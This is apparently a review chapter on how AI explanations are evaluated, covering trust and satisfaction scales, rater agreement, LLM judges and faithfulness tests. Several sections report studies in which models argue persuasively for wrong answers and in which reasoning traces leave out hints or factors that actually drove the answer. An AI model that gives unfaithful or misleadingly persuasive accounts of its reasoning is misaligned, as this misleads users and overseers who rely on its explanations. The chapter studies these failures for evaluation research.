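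The evidence that the satisfaction scale works is thin. Hoffman and colleagues asked eight volunteers to rate good and bad explanations of everyday technology, such as cruise control. The bad ones were sparse and contained irrelevant details and false statements. Average scores were 42.75 for the good explanations and 30.00 for the bad, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The published scale has eight five-point items and a maximum score of 40, so the volunteers evidently used a different version. Researchers still use the scale, for example in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025).

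A different problem with trust scales is that their designers had other machines in mind. Hoffman and colleagues took most of the items in their recommended trust scale from a questionnaire for drivers learning to use cruise control. A doctor with well-calibrated trust in an AI that is right 80% of the time should disagree with the scale's statement "I can count on it to be correct all the time", which will lower her trust score. Respondents also rate their agreement that the tool's outputs are very predictable and that it works very quickly. These statements suit cruise control better than a language model, whose answer may change when the user rephrases the question and whose speed is unrelated to its accuracy.

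The trust scale also assumes that people have used the system for some time, although many experiments last only minutes. Hoffman and colleagues recommend measuring trust repeatedly, because existing scales treat it as fixed and measure it once at the end. A single score can't show whether people's trust matches the system's reliability.

### A rubric of yes-or-no questions

Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrik's Cube*, replaced the rating scale with a sequence of yes-or-no judgements. The evaluator works through these steps:

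1. Does the explanation state the choice and give a reason for it? If not, the evaluation stops.
2. Is it grammatical, well worded, cohesive, concise, appropriate and coherent? If it fails on any of these, it is a bad "commentary" and the evaluation stops.
3. Does it offer evidence? If so, it is a "justification", and a good one if the evidence is plausible. Choosing an answer about somebody called Jack because the writer is also called Jack fails here.
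4. Does a good justification also use emotional language, or words such as "undeniably" or "presumably"? If so, it is an "argument", and a good one if the writer's stance is clear.

Galvan-Sosa and colleagues considered including clarity in the list but dropped it because they couldn't find a definition precise enough to apply. This raises doubts about the many rubrics on which raters score clarity without a definition.

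The dataset contains about 26,000 explanations of answers to multiple-choice questions. Six language models wrote most of them, and people wrote the rest. The questions covered common sense, logical fallacies, reading comprehension and essay grading. Two human experts graded 920 of the explanations, and GPT-4o graded those and another 4,140. They judged few to be bad. The fault in the models' bad explanations was nearly always wordiness, typically from repeating details in the question. Bad explanations by people more often had poor coherence or grammar.

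This result depends partly on the order of the steps. An explanation that is both wordy and based on implausible evidence fails at the second step, so the evaluator never judges its evidence. The rubric also doesn't cover whether the answer is right, so evaluators can use it to identify padding but not wrong recommendations. On essay grading, the models chose the correct grade only 47.58% of the time, yet the evaluators found few bad explanations.

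### Separate items for bias and harm

Some clinical rubrics rate harm separately, because a clear and complete answer can still be dangerous. An early example is in *Large language models encode clinical knowledge*, whose researchers consulted clinicians in the UK, the US and India. Raters judged whether an answer agreed with the scientific consensus, whether anything was missing, whether it could cause harm and how likely that harm was, and whether it might be biased. Tam and colleagues quote shorter versions of these questions from a later study, in which raters scored from 1 to 5 whether the information was "balanced and unbiased" and marked yes or no for whether it was potentially harmful.

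Not every study asks raters directly about harm or trust. In *Accuracy and Knowledge Base Evaluation of ChatGPT-4o, Gemini-2.0-Flash, and DeepSeek-V3*, a study of answers about weight-loss surgery, the researchers acknowledge that they considered harm only through correctness and inferred trust from the experts' scores.

Raters can use a questionnaire item on bias to flag a stereotype or a one-sided account, but the item can't replace a name-swap audit because they see only one version of each case.

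### How far raters agree

If two doctors sort explanations into clear and unclear, they will agree on some of them by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose the doctors agree on 80 explanations out of 100. If each of them calls 50 explanations clear, chance agreement is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50, and kappa is 0.60. If each calls 85 clear, chance agreement is 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745, and kappa is 0.22. In the second case, each doctor finds 15 explanations unclear, but only 5 of these are the same. A hospital removing unclear explanations would therefore remove a largely different set depending on which doctor it asked.

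Related statistics suit other kinds of rating. Weighted kappa treats ratings of 4 and 5 as a smaller disagreement than ratings of 1 and 5. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters, even if some skip items. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is for numerical scores. For all of them, 1 means perfect agreement and values near 0 mean agreement no better than chance.

In *Reliability, Quality, and Readability of Freely Available Large Language Models* (Coskun, Inan and colleagues, 2026), two surgeons rated 120 answers about perforated peptic ulcers without knowing which of five models had written each one. For overall quality on a five-point scale, the ICC, which measures the reliability of the two surgeons' average score, was 0.507, and the weighted kappa, which measures the agreement between them, was 0.337. At that level of agreement, a study would need to average the ratings of about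 eight surgeons to reach a reliability of 0.80.

The surgeons also used a longer scale, from 8 to 40, and their scores for the same answer could differ by about 10 points. The models fell into a better and a worse group, only 4.3 points apart. Averages over 24 answers per model can show a gap of that size, but one surgeon's score for one answer is too unreliable to show it.

Agreement between raters also depends on the rating scale. In *Domain-Specific vs. General-Purpose Large Language Models in Orthodontics*, Aksakallı, Giray and Temel (2026) asked four orthodontists to rate answers from four models, including one the researchers had built. The ICC was 0.729 for usefulness but 0.435 for the quality of the sources, although the same people rated the same answers. Aksakallı and colleagues also cite an earlier orthodontic study with a kappa of 0.004, which is practically chance agreement.

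Adding raters averages out random disagreement, but it won't help if raters are judging by different criteria, such as one who wants a short answer and another who wants every option covered. Coskun and colleagues found that longer answers received higher scores, with a rank correlation of 0.717, whereas Galvan-Sosa and colleagues' rubric penalises superfluous text. An explanation could therefore score well on one instrument and badly on the other. Raters can also agree on a judgement that is wrong. Coskun and colleagues warn that neither of their scales flags harmful advice or tests whether a recommendation is correct.

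### Expectations and experience

People's opinions of explanations can change sharply once they read some. Di Bonaventura, Siciliani and colleagues (2024), in *Is Explanation All You Need?*, asked 15 AI researchers how useful and trustworthy they would consider a system that explained its classifications, compared with one that only classified. The researchers answered on a five-point scale, then had an hour to rate language models' explanations of why each of up to 70 texts was or wasn't abusive. Afterwards they answered the same two questions about usefulness and trustworthiness again.

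After the exercise, the researchers' usefulness ratings fell by 47.78% and their trustworthiness ratings by 64.32%. More than half had given the highest usefulness score beforehand, but the most common score afterwards was the second lowest. They complained mainly about logical errors and vagueness, and two of the 15 reported cultural bias such as stereotypes.

The direction of the change is more informative than its size. The models were small and already old, including FLAN-T5 and the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, so the percentages don't apply to current systems. The study had no comparison group, and agreement between raters was low (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.38). Participants also rejected 38.55% of the supposedly correct reference explanations. The 64% fall in average trust is hard to reconcile with the distribution of answers, because Di Bonaventura and colleagues put the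 share who chose the worst score at "above 30%", and a fall that large would seem to require a majority.

Eleven of the 15 raters wanted explanations that made sense to a human reader, and only three wanted explanations that matched the model's reasoning. Their ratings therefore measure plausibility much more than faithfulness.

A survey in Hannover recorded doctors' opinions before any such exposure. Stalp, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Physicians' acceptance of large language model–based clinical decision support tools*, questioned 29 of the 38 physicians in a university department of obstetrics and gynaecology about a tool that would recommend cancer treatments. The physicians read a scenario but did not use a tool. Only seven of the 29 focused on gynaecological oncology.

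On a scale from 1 to 7, the median answer was 7 for willingness to try the tool, 6 for intending to use it regularly and 6 for expecting it to improve their decisions. The median for general trust in its recommendations was lower, at 4. Respondents wanted the tool to state its uncertainty and cite its evidence (median 7 for both), and they rejected adopting recommendations without checking them (median 1). Stalp and colleagues suspect that some respondents simply tended to agree with the statements.

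These answers show designers what doctors would demand of such a tool. Like Di Bonaventura and colleagues' participants, the doctors had high hopes, but their answers are poor evidence of how they would behave with a real tool or what they would think of it after using it.

Interviews can get closer to people's experience than ratings or questionnaires. For *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 doctors training in general practice in Germany. Fifteen used AI at least several times a week. Most of the doctors used it to suggest diagnoses they might have missed. Twelve had encountered false or contradictory output, often invented references. Twelve compared answers with guidelines or other standard sources, and six checked the sources the AI supplied.

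One trainee described the ideal: "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded." Nine others described a false sense of security, for example when the AI reached the same diagnosis, and three said an answer had almost influenced them strongly. Several pointed out that they could recognise a mistake only if they already knew the subject well enough.

The main limit of asking practitioners about errors is that they can report only the mistakes they noticed. Five trainees said they had seen few or no hallucinations, which may mean that they asked easier questions, used better tools or checked less. Interviews with 17 volunteers can't establish which, but they do suggest situations to test in experiments, such as a doctor and an AI agreeing on the wrong diagnosis.

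### Preference and trust against performance

Hoffman and colleagues note that many users may be satisfied with shallow explanations, so satisfied readers may have learned nothing. Researchers can check whether readers learned anything by asking them to predict what the AI will do next, or by watching them make decisions.

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared these approaches in a task about food. A simulated AI judged from a photograph whether a meal's fat content exceeded a given percentage, and was right 75% of the time. One kind of explanation showed four photographs of similar meals, and the other listed the ingredients the AI had recognised.

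In the first experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer from explanations that showed photographs or listed ingredients. They did equally well with both kinds, but trusted the AI more when it showed photographs, and 62% said they would prefer that version for judging meals. In the second experiment, 102 people judged the meals themselves, and 65 of them received recommendations with explanations. This time, 63% preferred the ingredient lists.

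| Result when people judged the meals | Similar photographs | Ingredient list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People trusted the AI more with ingredient lists, but they recovered from its mistakes less often. Choosing between the two designs by questionnaire would have meant picking the one that let more errors through. The prediction task would not have helped either, because performance did not differ between the designs and people's preference was reversed.

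In a third study, 11 people did the same judging task while thinking aloud, and eight of them again preferred the photographs. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that talking made them study the explanations more carefully. If so, questionnaire answers depend partly on what the researcher had people do beforehand.

People who saw explanations trusted the AI more than people who saw only its recommendations, found it more helpful, and were more accurate (74% against 68%). The ratings therefore correctly indicated that explanations helped, but they were misleading about which explanation helped people catch mistakes. The difference in trust between the two designs was small, the participants were members of the public, and no language model was involved. Still, Buçinca and colleagues obtained the same main results when they repeated both experiments. They also cite work by Lakkaraju and Bastani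 in which misleading explanations made people almost ten times as likely to trust a biased model as truthful explanations did.

### The case for ratings

Ratings are still useful. Two surgeons can score 120 answers without putting a patient at risk, whereas a controlled experiment needs many more doctors and cases. Raters are also good at finding text that is irrelevant, contradictory or impossible to follow. It makes sense to reject explanations that practitioners can't understand before paying for an experiment, since they are unlikely to help, but a high score shows only that an explanation is worth testing.

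Ratings may also help predict whether people will use a tool. Buçinca and colleagues accept that trust and preference may indicate whether people will pay attention to an AI and follow its recommendations. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that the most powerful and direct way to evaluate a system may be to look at how readily people adopt it. They recall that developers of early medical systems added explanations because doctors would not accept a diagnosis on faith.

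A tool can help doctors only if they use it, but their using it is weak evidence that it helps. A hospital that bought whichever tool its doctors liked best could end up with the equivalent of the ingredient lists. It would do better to use ratings to discard tools that doctors find unusable, then choose among the rest by how well doctors decide with them, especially when the AI is wrong.

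## Scoring by software and by other language models

Many researchers use software to rate explanations. The oldest programs compare an explanation with a human-written text. Newer ones use a language model to grade the explanation or stand in for its reader.

### Word overlap

BLEU and ROUGE, which come from research on translation and summarisation, count the words or short runs of words that a new text shares with a reference text. BLEU mainly measures how much of the new text appears in the reference, while ROUGE mainly measures how much of the reference appears in the new text.

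Suppose the reference explanation is "High cholesterol raises this patient's risk". The sentence "High cholesterol lowers this patient's risk" shares five of its six words with the reference, so it scores 0.83 on single-word overlap, although it means the opposite. "Her lipid levels make hypertension more likely" makes nearly the same point as the reference and scores 0. Finding a reference is also a problem, because usually nobody has written down even one of the many good explanations a recommendation can have.

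In *G-EVAL*, Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) compared such scores with human ratings of news summaries. The rank correlation, which would be 1 if the scores and the people ranked the summaries identically, was about 0.2 for ROUGE. It was only 0.225 for BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of meaning instead of words. ROUGE does much better on some other collections of summaries. *Is ChatGPT a Good NLG Evaluator?* (2023) attributes this to the raters of those collections, who had also compared each summary with the reference and so rewarded resemblance to it.

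ROUGE and a language model acting as judge can rank explanations in opposite orders. In *How Prompting Shapes LLM-Generated Explanations for Recommender Systems*, Oshchepkov and Tommasel tested four prompts for explaining why a system had recommended a song or a film. For songs, a bare prompt scored 0.419 on ROUGE, against 0.259 for one that asked the model to write like a critic, but the judge much preferred the critic-style explanations. Neither result establishes which explanations were better, because the judge's preference isn't proof of quality and ROUGE was measuring resemblance to a fill-in-the-blanks template, as the researchers acknowledge.

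### How a language model grades an explanation

Liu and colleagues' method, G-Eval, is a common way to set up an LLM judge. It works like this:

1. The researcher describes the task and defines one criterion, such as coherence, with a scale from 1 to 5.
2. The judge writes a list of evaluation steps based on that definition.
3. The researcher gives the judge the definition, the steps, the source material and the text, along with a form that has a blank for the score.
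4. A program averages the possible scores, weighting each by the probability that the judge assigns to it.

If the judge gives a 10% probability to a score of 3, 60% to 4 and 30% to 5, the weighted average is 4.2. Without this averaging, judges give whole numbers and often the same one, so many texts tie. Liu and colleagues couldn't get GPT-4's probabilities, so they asked it for a score 20 times and used the frequency of each score instead.

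With GPT-4 as the judge, the rank correlation with human ratings was 0.514, which is far better than ROUGE but still leaves plenty of disagreement. Removing the self-written steps lowered the correlation only to 0.500. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and newer models' ratings may match human ratings more closely.

Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *From XAI to Stories*, adapted the method to explanations. Their judge grades helpfulness by playing a user with no technical background. It checks whether the language is plain, whether there are clues about accuracy, such as past errors or a margin of uncertainty, and whether a lay reader could judge from the explanation how close the prediction is. It also marks down jargon. The grade is a model's opinion about whether a reader would benefit, not a direct measure of usefulness.

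A judge can also compare two texts and pick the better one. In *LLM Comparative Assessment* (2023), comparing every pair of texts in both orders matched human ratings better than G-Eval did in most settings. The number of comparisons rises quickly with the number of texts, and 100 explanations require 9,900.

### Biases and the usual controls

Lukassen and colleagues list three well-known biases. Judges may favour a text because of its position in a list, because it is longer, or because a model from their own family wrote it.

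Position bias is the easiest to deal with, because researchers can randomise the order or run each comparison in both orders. For length bias, they can impose a limit, as Lukassen and colleagues did by allowing at most six bullet points and 200 words. Checking a judge against human ratings may not expose length bias, since people may share it. The surgeons in Coskun and colleagues' study also gave longer answers higher scores.

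A judge model's preference for text from its own family is harder to remove. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 grade summaries by freelance writers and by GPT-3.5. It gave GPT-3.5's summaries higher average scores even when people had preferred the human ones. The people agreed little with each other (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.07), so this is weak evidence that GPT-4 was wrong. Liu and colleagues warn that a model trained to score well with such a judge could reinforce its own tendencies. The best control is a judge from a family that wrote none of the texts. Averaging the scores of several judges is more common, but it only reduces the bias.

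### Persuasive explanations of wrong answers

None of these controls helps if the judge finds a bad argument convincing. In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024) asked language models to argue for the second-best answer to 500 common-sense questions. When the question was what the government sometimes has too much of, GPT-3.5 argued that "trouble" was "definitely" correct, though the researchers counted it as wrong.

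People rated how convincing each wrong answer was, on a scale from 1 to 5, before and after reading the explanation. GPT-4's explanations raised the average by 0.57, from 2.96 to 3.53, while those by Claude and GPT-3.5 raised it by only 0.06 and 0.10. People also gave GPT-4's explanations 4.68 out of 5 for factual correctness, although all of them defended wrong answers. An explanation can defend a wrong answer with true statements by using facts selectively or by changing the question without saying so.

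Scores from two of the three LLM evaluators moved in the same direction. Vicuna's average rose from 1.64 to 3.01 and WizardLM's from 3.35 to 3.70, while Mixtral's barely changed. These numbers are somewhat suspect because the paper prints the same before-and-after scores for explanations by GPT-4, Claude and GPT-3.5, and three different sets of texts are unlikely to produce identical results. The models are also old, the prompts asked for persuasion, and many of the wrong answers were nearly right. The experiment shows that an LLM judge can be misled in the same way as a person, but gives little idea of how often a current one would be.

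Oshchepkov and Tommasel's recommender study shows a similar weakness without any wrong answers. Two of their systems personalised their recommendations, while the third offered everyone the most popular items. The third performed much worse, with about 13% of its top ten songs matching what users went on to play in the test data, against 31% and 37% for the other two.

| Average score from the LLM judge, songs | Template | Language model writing as a critic |
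| --- | --- | --- |
| Similar-users system (personalised) | 3.75 | 4.45 |
| Hidden-patterns system (personalised) | 3.71 | 4.51 |
| Popularity system (not personalised) | 1.93 | 4.18 |

With templates, the popularity system was almost two points behind. Fluent text reduced the gap to about 0.3, because the language model had information about each user's tastes and linked the popular song to them, although those tastes had played no part in the recommendation. The transparency scores are the most worrying, because the template, which truthfully attributed the recommendation to the song's popularity, got 1.01 out of 5, while the critic's version got 3.40.

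Oshchepkov and Tommasel suggest that designers could therefore treat the quality of recommendations and the quality of explanations separately, though they also warn of overpersuasion. The warning seems more important, because a practitioner who uses explanations to tell a good system from a bad one would lose the information she needs. The study used no human readers and a single judge, GPT-4.1-mini, which also wrote the explanations in the table, so it can't show whether people would be fooled to the same extent.

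### High scores for 660 energy explanations

In their first study, Lukassen and colleagues used LLM judges on a larger scale. Four forecasting models predicted the weekly electricity consumption of a household near Paris. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and the much smaller Llama-3-8B explained the forecasts to a lay reader, using up to eight kinds of prompt. Only some prompts included feature attributions, which came from SHAP or from LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the forecasting model's behaviour around one prediction. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 graded all 660 explanations for accuracy, relevance to lay users, relevance to experts and helpfulness.

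The scores were high, averaging 4.66 out of 5 for DeepSeek-R1's explanations, 4.29 for GPT-4o's and 3.90 for Llama-3-8B's. The gaps may be somewhat exaggerated, because both judges graded explanations from their own model families and neither was a Llama model. Still, a model as small as Llama-3-8B probably did write worse explanations.

Feature attributions made almost no difference to the scores. Explanations averaged 4.28 with either SHAP or LIME and 4.24 with neither. Even for accuracy, those written without attributions scored 4.49, because the judge had to compare the text with the information in the prompt and ignore anything the prompt had left out. An explanation could therefore score close to the maximum for accuracy even if it was written without information about which inputs had driven the forecast. This is a reasonable test for invented numbers, but it can't detect an unfaithful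 account of the forecasting model.

Lukassen and colleagues' conclusion that telling the writer to think step by step lowered quality also looks wrong. The two prompts that did so averaged 4.17 and 4.01, against 4.35 for a plain prompt. But DeepSeek-R1, the best writer, never used the step-by-step prompts, and its absence lowered their averages. When the judges ranked all eight prompts on matched sets of explanations, one of the step-by-step prompts came third, ahead of the plain one.

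### Five tasks with simulated readers

In *Quality Without Usefulness*, the same group (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) asked whether explanations of this quality help anyone with a task. They kept a combination that had scored well (the best forecasting model, SHAP and a plain prompt) and had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 each explain forecasts for 60 weeks. They then collected 2,730 judgments on five tasks.

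All the results that follow come from simulated readers. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 were instructed to answer as someone with a limited background in machine learning and statistics. In each comparison, they received the same figures, including the SHAP attributions, with or without the written explanation.

| Task | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation | Confidence (1–5) without / with |
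| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Judge how large the forecast's error is | 41.7% | 39.2% | 3.81 / 3.92 |
| 2. The same, with a placebic control | 45.0% | 47.9% (placebo 45.8%) | 3.81 / 3.95 (placebo 3.90) |
| 3. Predict how the forecast moves if inputs change | 53.3% | 57.9% | 3.97 / 4.00 |
| 4. Judge the error after studying five solved examples | 36.4% | 40.5% | 3.57 / 3.57 |
| 5a. Recognise a reliable forecast | 95.0% | 98.3% | 3.98 / 3.99 |
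| 5b. Recognise an unreliable forecast | 30.0% | 15.0% | 3.82 / 3.89 |

In the first task, readers placed the error in one of four ranges: under 5%, 5–15%, 15–30%, or over 30%. For one week in November 2009, the forecast was 175 kWh. The conclusion of GPT-4o's explanation was "You can reasonably trust the prediction", with a suggested margin of 25 kWh. The household used 208 kWh, 33 more than forecast.

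The fall from 41.7% to 39.2% is not statistically significant, and it probably has nothing to do with the explanations. The researchers counted replies as wrong if their program couldn't read them, and there were more of these when readers had an explanation. Without those replies, the scores are 46.7% without explanations and 46.5% with them. Both are below the 48.3% that a reader would have scored by answering "5–15%" every time.

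The second task separates the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of its presence. Some readers got the explanation for the right week, and others got a placebo, which was the explanation for a different week. Accuracy hardly differed. Confidence rose significantly with the right explanation, from 3.81 to 3.95. With the placebo it rose to 3.90, which narrowly missed significance. The difference between the right explanation and the placebo was not significant either.

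Lukassen and colleagues conclude that adding text raised confidence, whatever the text contained. They compare this with a 1978 experiment by Langer, Blank and Chanowitz on justifications that carry no information, and cite work by Shymanski, Brue and Sen in which users found placebic explanations as satisfying as ones they could act on. Their conclusion is plausible, but the rise was only about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. In the first task, the explanation did not significantly raise confidence once readers had the figures. The explanations for different weeks also carried some information, because they described the same forecasting model and could repeat its typical error.

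Results in the third and fourth tasks favoured the explanations, but not significantly. In the fourth task, the five solved examples had explanations but the week to be judged did not, and confidence didn't change.

### Missed warnings in the fifth task

For the fifth task, the researchers replaced the previous weeks' consumption with values that made no sense for the season, extremely low in winter and extremely high in summer. They reran the forecasting model and SHAP on these inputs, and the language models explained the results. Readers had to say whether each forecast was reliable.

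They caught 30% of the bad forecasts without an explanation and 15% with one, which is the study's strongest result (p = 0.0003). The explanations described the SHAP attributions correctly but presented nonsensical inputs as normal, even though the language models surely had the information that French households use more electricity in winter.

The average combines two very different results. DeepSeek-R1's detection rate fell from 55% to 29%, while GPT-4o's started at 5%, so it had little room to fall, and dropped to under 1%. The evidence that explanations hide failures therefore comes mostly from DeepSeek-R1.

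With explanations, readers also raised fewer false alarms, flagging 1.7% of good forecasts instead of 5%. Their ability to tell good forecasts from bad ones, measured by d′ from signal detection theory, was about 1.1 both with and without explanations. Detection therefore got worse because readers became more inclined to call any forecast reliable, which resembles the doctor's deference in the X-ray example. Lukassen and colleagues suggest showing a separate warning about unusual inputs before the explanation, so that fluent prose can't obscure it.

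### What the null results can bear

A difference that isn't significant may mean that there is no effect or that there are too few data to detect one. An equivalence test tries to distinguish the two. Lukassen and colleagues first decided that an effect would be too small to matter if its odds ratio was between 0.84 and 1.20. (The odds ratio is the odds of a correct answer with the explanation divided by the odds without it.) If accuracy is 40% without the explanation, this range corresponds to about 36% to 44% with it. They called an effect practically zero only if, given the data, the probability that the true effect lay in this range was at least 95%.

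The probabilities for the first four tasks were between 13% and 45%, so none passed. For the first task, the direct comparison gives an odds ratio of 0.83, with a 95% interval from 0.47 to 1.48, so the explanation might have halved the odds of a correct answer or raised them by nearly half. For the fourth task, the interval extends to 4.61. The study found no gain in accuracy, but these intervals are too wide to rule one out, so its claim that high-quality explanations "do not" translate into usefulness is too strong.

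More data wouldn't answer the question, because the design gave explanations little chance to help. Nobody estimated Guo, Ustun and Hullman's theoretic value for the first task, so it is unclear whether the inputs contain enough information to judge the size of an error.

Using GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 as readers makes the problem worse. The explanations are meant for lay people who can't interpret a list of SHAP values, but both models can interpret one and were given it in every comparison, so the prose mostly repeated information they already had. A homeowner might gain a lot from the same six bullet points, though Lukassen and colleagues suspect she might also be more easily reassured by them.

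### Simulated and real users

Researchers can test whether a simulated reader predicts a real one, and the evidence so far is discouraging. Nature Asia's *LLMs may not improve public medical decision-making* (2026) describes a randomised experiment by Bean, Mahdi and colleagues. They gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios, such as a case of gallstones, and asked them to name the condition and decide what to do. Participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while the control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

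| | Models alone | People using the models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identified a relevant condition | 94.9% | under 34.5% |
| Chose a correct course of action | 56.3% | under 44.2% |

People with a language model did no better than the control group. The researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that participants often gave the models incomplete or wrong information, and that the models sometimes gave misleading answers. They conclude that neither existing benchmarks nor simulated interactions predict such problems.

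Bean and colleagues' results don't transfer directly to explanations. Their participants had to describe symptoms and keep a conversation going, whereas a loan officer reading an explanation already has the recommendation and the file. The table also compares people with a model working alone, which isn't the same as a model imitating a person. But it shows how much can go wrong between a capable model and its user, and a simulated user may leave out those failures. A language model told to act like a layperson still processes every word and doesn't tire or forget to mention a symptom. According to Lukassen and colleagues, earlier work by Bombassei De Bona and colleagues found that LLM judges reproduce people's broad conclusions about explanations but are weaker at checking numbers, which the electricity tasks required.

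Simulated readers are still a cheap way to find where an explanation might do damage. Testing 60 weeks of forecasts under every condition would take many paid participants, but two language models can do it for very little money. The fall in detection from 30% to 15% is a good reason to run the fifth task with people, but we can't be certain how they would respond until someone does.

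## Tests of whether an explanation describes the model's real reasons

Neither human raters nor LLM judges can tell from an explanation's text alone whether it is faithful, because the text doesn't contain the computation that produced the recommendation. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review of ways to grade medical reasoning, therefore recommends measuring faithfulness separately, by experiment. The experimenter changes something in the case and checks whether the output changes as the explanation implies it should.

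Both decision-makers and the people affected by their decisions need faithful explanations. A loan officer can overrule a rejection based on an applicant's postcode, but only if the explanation mentions the postcode. A doctor who knows that a referral model relies heavily on age can expect it to miss serious illness in young patients. A person who is refused a loan deserves to know the actual reasons, which is close to what the EU's Court of Justice requires.

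### Changing a factor, or keeping only that factor

Suppose a model rejects a loan application and cites the applicant's income and debts. A tester edits the application and runs each version ten times, because a language model may answer the same question differently each time.

| Version of the application | Rejections in 10 runs | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged | 10 | |
| Much higher income | 9 | Necessity of income: 0.1 |
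| No debts | 8 | Necessity of debts: 0.2 |
| Different postcode | 1 | Necessity of postcode: 0.9 |
| Only income and debts kept | 3 | Sufficiency of income and debts together: 0.3 |
| Only postcode kept | 9 | Sufficiency of postcode: 0.9 |

A factor's necessity is how often the output changes when the tester changes that factor. Its sufficiency is how often the output stays the same when the tester keeps that factor and removes the others. Here the postcode caused the rejection, but the explanation left it out.

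The necessity and sufficiency scores can differ even when an explanation cites a real reason. If an applicant has a low income and heavy debts, and either would be enough for a rejection, raising the income alone doesn't change the decision. Income then has low necessity but high sufficiency, and citing it was reasonable.

In *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026), Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues at the financial company BNY ran both tests on current models, using two tasks. For the first, they wrote 100 synthetic client profiles with 18 details each, such as age, assets and financial goals, and asked models to choose one of 13 financial advisors for each client. In the second, models rated the risk of 100 chatbot prompts from 1 to 5. Each prompt contained three or four risky passages, such as a request for illegal advice. In both tasks, the models also had to list, in order, the three factors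 that had most influenced their output.

Pawar and colleagues measured necessity in the advisor task by replacing one detail with a very different value, and sufficiency by masking the other 17 details. In the risk task, they deleted passages instead. They ran each edited version three times. They count eight models, but four are GPT-5.4 with different amounts of reasoning.

| Average across models | Choosing an advisor | Rating risk |
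| --- | --- | --- |
| Rank correlation between stated order and necessity | 0.349 | 0.431 |
| Rank correlation between stated order and sufficiency | 0.354 | 0.580 |
| Responses in which an unnamed factor had higher necessity than the weakest named one | 57.6% | 25.8% |
| The same for sufficiency | 58.1% | 8.9% |

These explanations contain real information, but a reader can't rely on them to name the three most important factors. The weak agreement probably isn't due to the models misunderstanding the task, because the instructions told them to consider what would happen if a factor were different or were the only one known. In the risk task, models most often cited attempts to get round the chatbot's safety rules, but openly harmful requests affected the score more, so a reviewer who trusted the explanations would have looked at the wrong passages.

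The 58% figures overstate the problem. In the advisor task, they compare the strongest of 15 unnamed factors with the weakest of three named ones, and with only three runs per factor, chance could easily affect the results. The three named factors had an average necessity of 0.584, slightly above the 0.561 for the three strongest unnamed ones. So the models named factors that mattered but left out others that mattered about as much.

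More reasoning helped GPT-5.4 choose which factors to name. The share of advisor explanations that left out a factor with higher sufficiency fell from 76% without reasoning to 40% at the highest setting. The order of the named factors did not improve as steadily.

Pawar and colleagues made the models choose factors from a fixed list, and 24% of the chosen factors changed between repeated queries. When models could use their own words, 93% changed, partly because the test counted paraphrases as changes. Practitioners usually read free-text explanations, which are harder to test than the choices from a list that this study measured.

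A tester can also ask the model which edit would change its decision, and then make that edit. A rejected loan applicant would find it useful to know, for example, that the bank would have approved her loan if she had owed £3,000 less. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models more often proposed edits that changed their decisions. Prompting the models with a rationale made the proposed edits smaller and closer to human reasoning, but less faithful. Tuning a prompt until the explanations look right could therefore make them less accurate.

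### Removing steps from a reasoning trace

A tester can delete one step of a reasoning trace at a time and see whether the answer changes. Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, did this with closed-source models on medical exam questions. Few steps were necessary on their own, and deleting a step improved accuracy more often than it reduced it. Physicians who read the explanations distinguished between the models, but lay readers rated all of them about equally good.

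*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested 16 models in a similar way. In most general-purpose models, under 18% of steps were necessary. In OpenAI's o4-mini, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, between 74% and 88% of steps were necessary on five of six tasks, but only 24% were necessary on medical questions.

These results don't prove that the traces are false. As the review of medical rubrics points out, deleting a single step can't distinguish a step the model ignored from one that repeats something elsewhere in the trace. A model may also write out steps for an easy problem that it could have answered without them. But the low medical scores mean a doctor shouldn't assume that the steps she reads led to the diagnosis.

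### Planting a hint

A more direct test adds something to the prompt that should not affect the answer. Suppose a model recommends referring a patient to a specialist, but reverses its recommendation when the tester adds the sentence "A senior consultant believes this patient does not need a referral." The model's explanation is unfaithful if it leaves out the consultant and says, for example, that the symptoms are mild.

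Turpin and colleagues established this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They found that suggested answers and other biasing features in a prompt changed models' answers, but the models' reasoning didn't mention these features. Models also gave answers that matched social stereotypes and justified them on other grounds. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested models trained to reason at length. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint changed the answer in those tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

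Young repeated the test with 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 multiple-choice questions. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases the model switched to that answer, and in 69.7% of those cases the reasoning trace acknowledged the hint. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models and was only weakly related to model size.

Models also acknowledged some kinds of hints more often than others: 79.4% of the time for hints presented as coming from a stolen answer key, 53.9% for a professor's opinion, and 35.5% for a statement that the model itself had given the same answer before. The two kinds acknowledged less often are the most likely to occur at work, where a doctor may mention a colleague's view or return to an earlier conversation.

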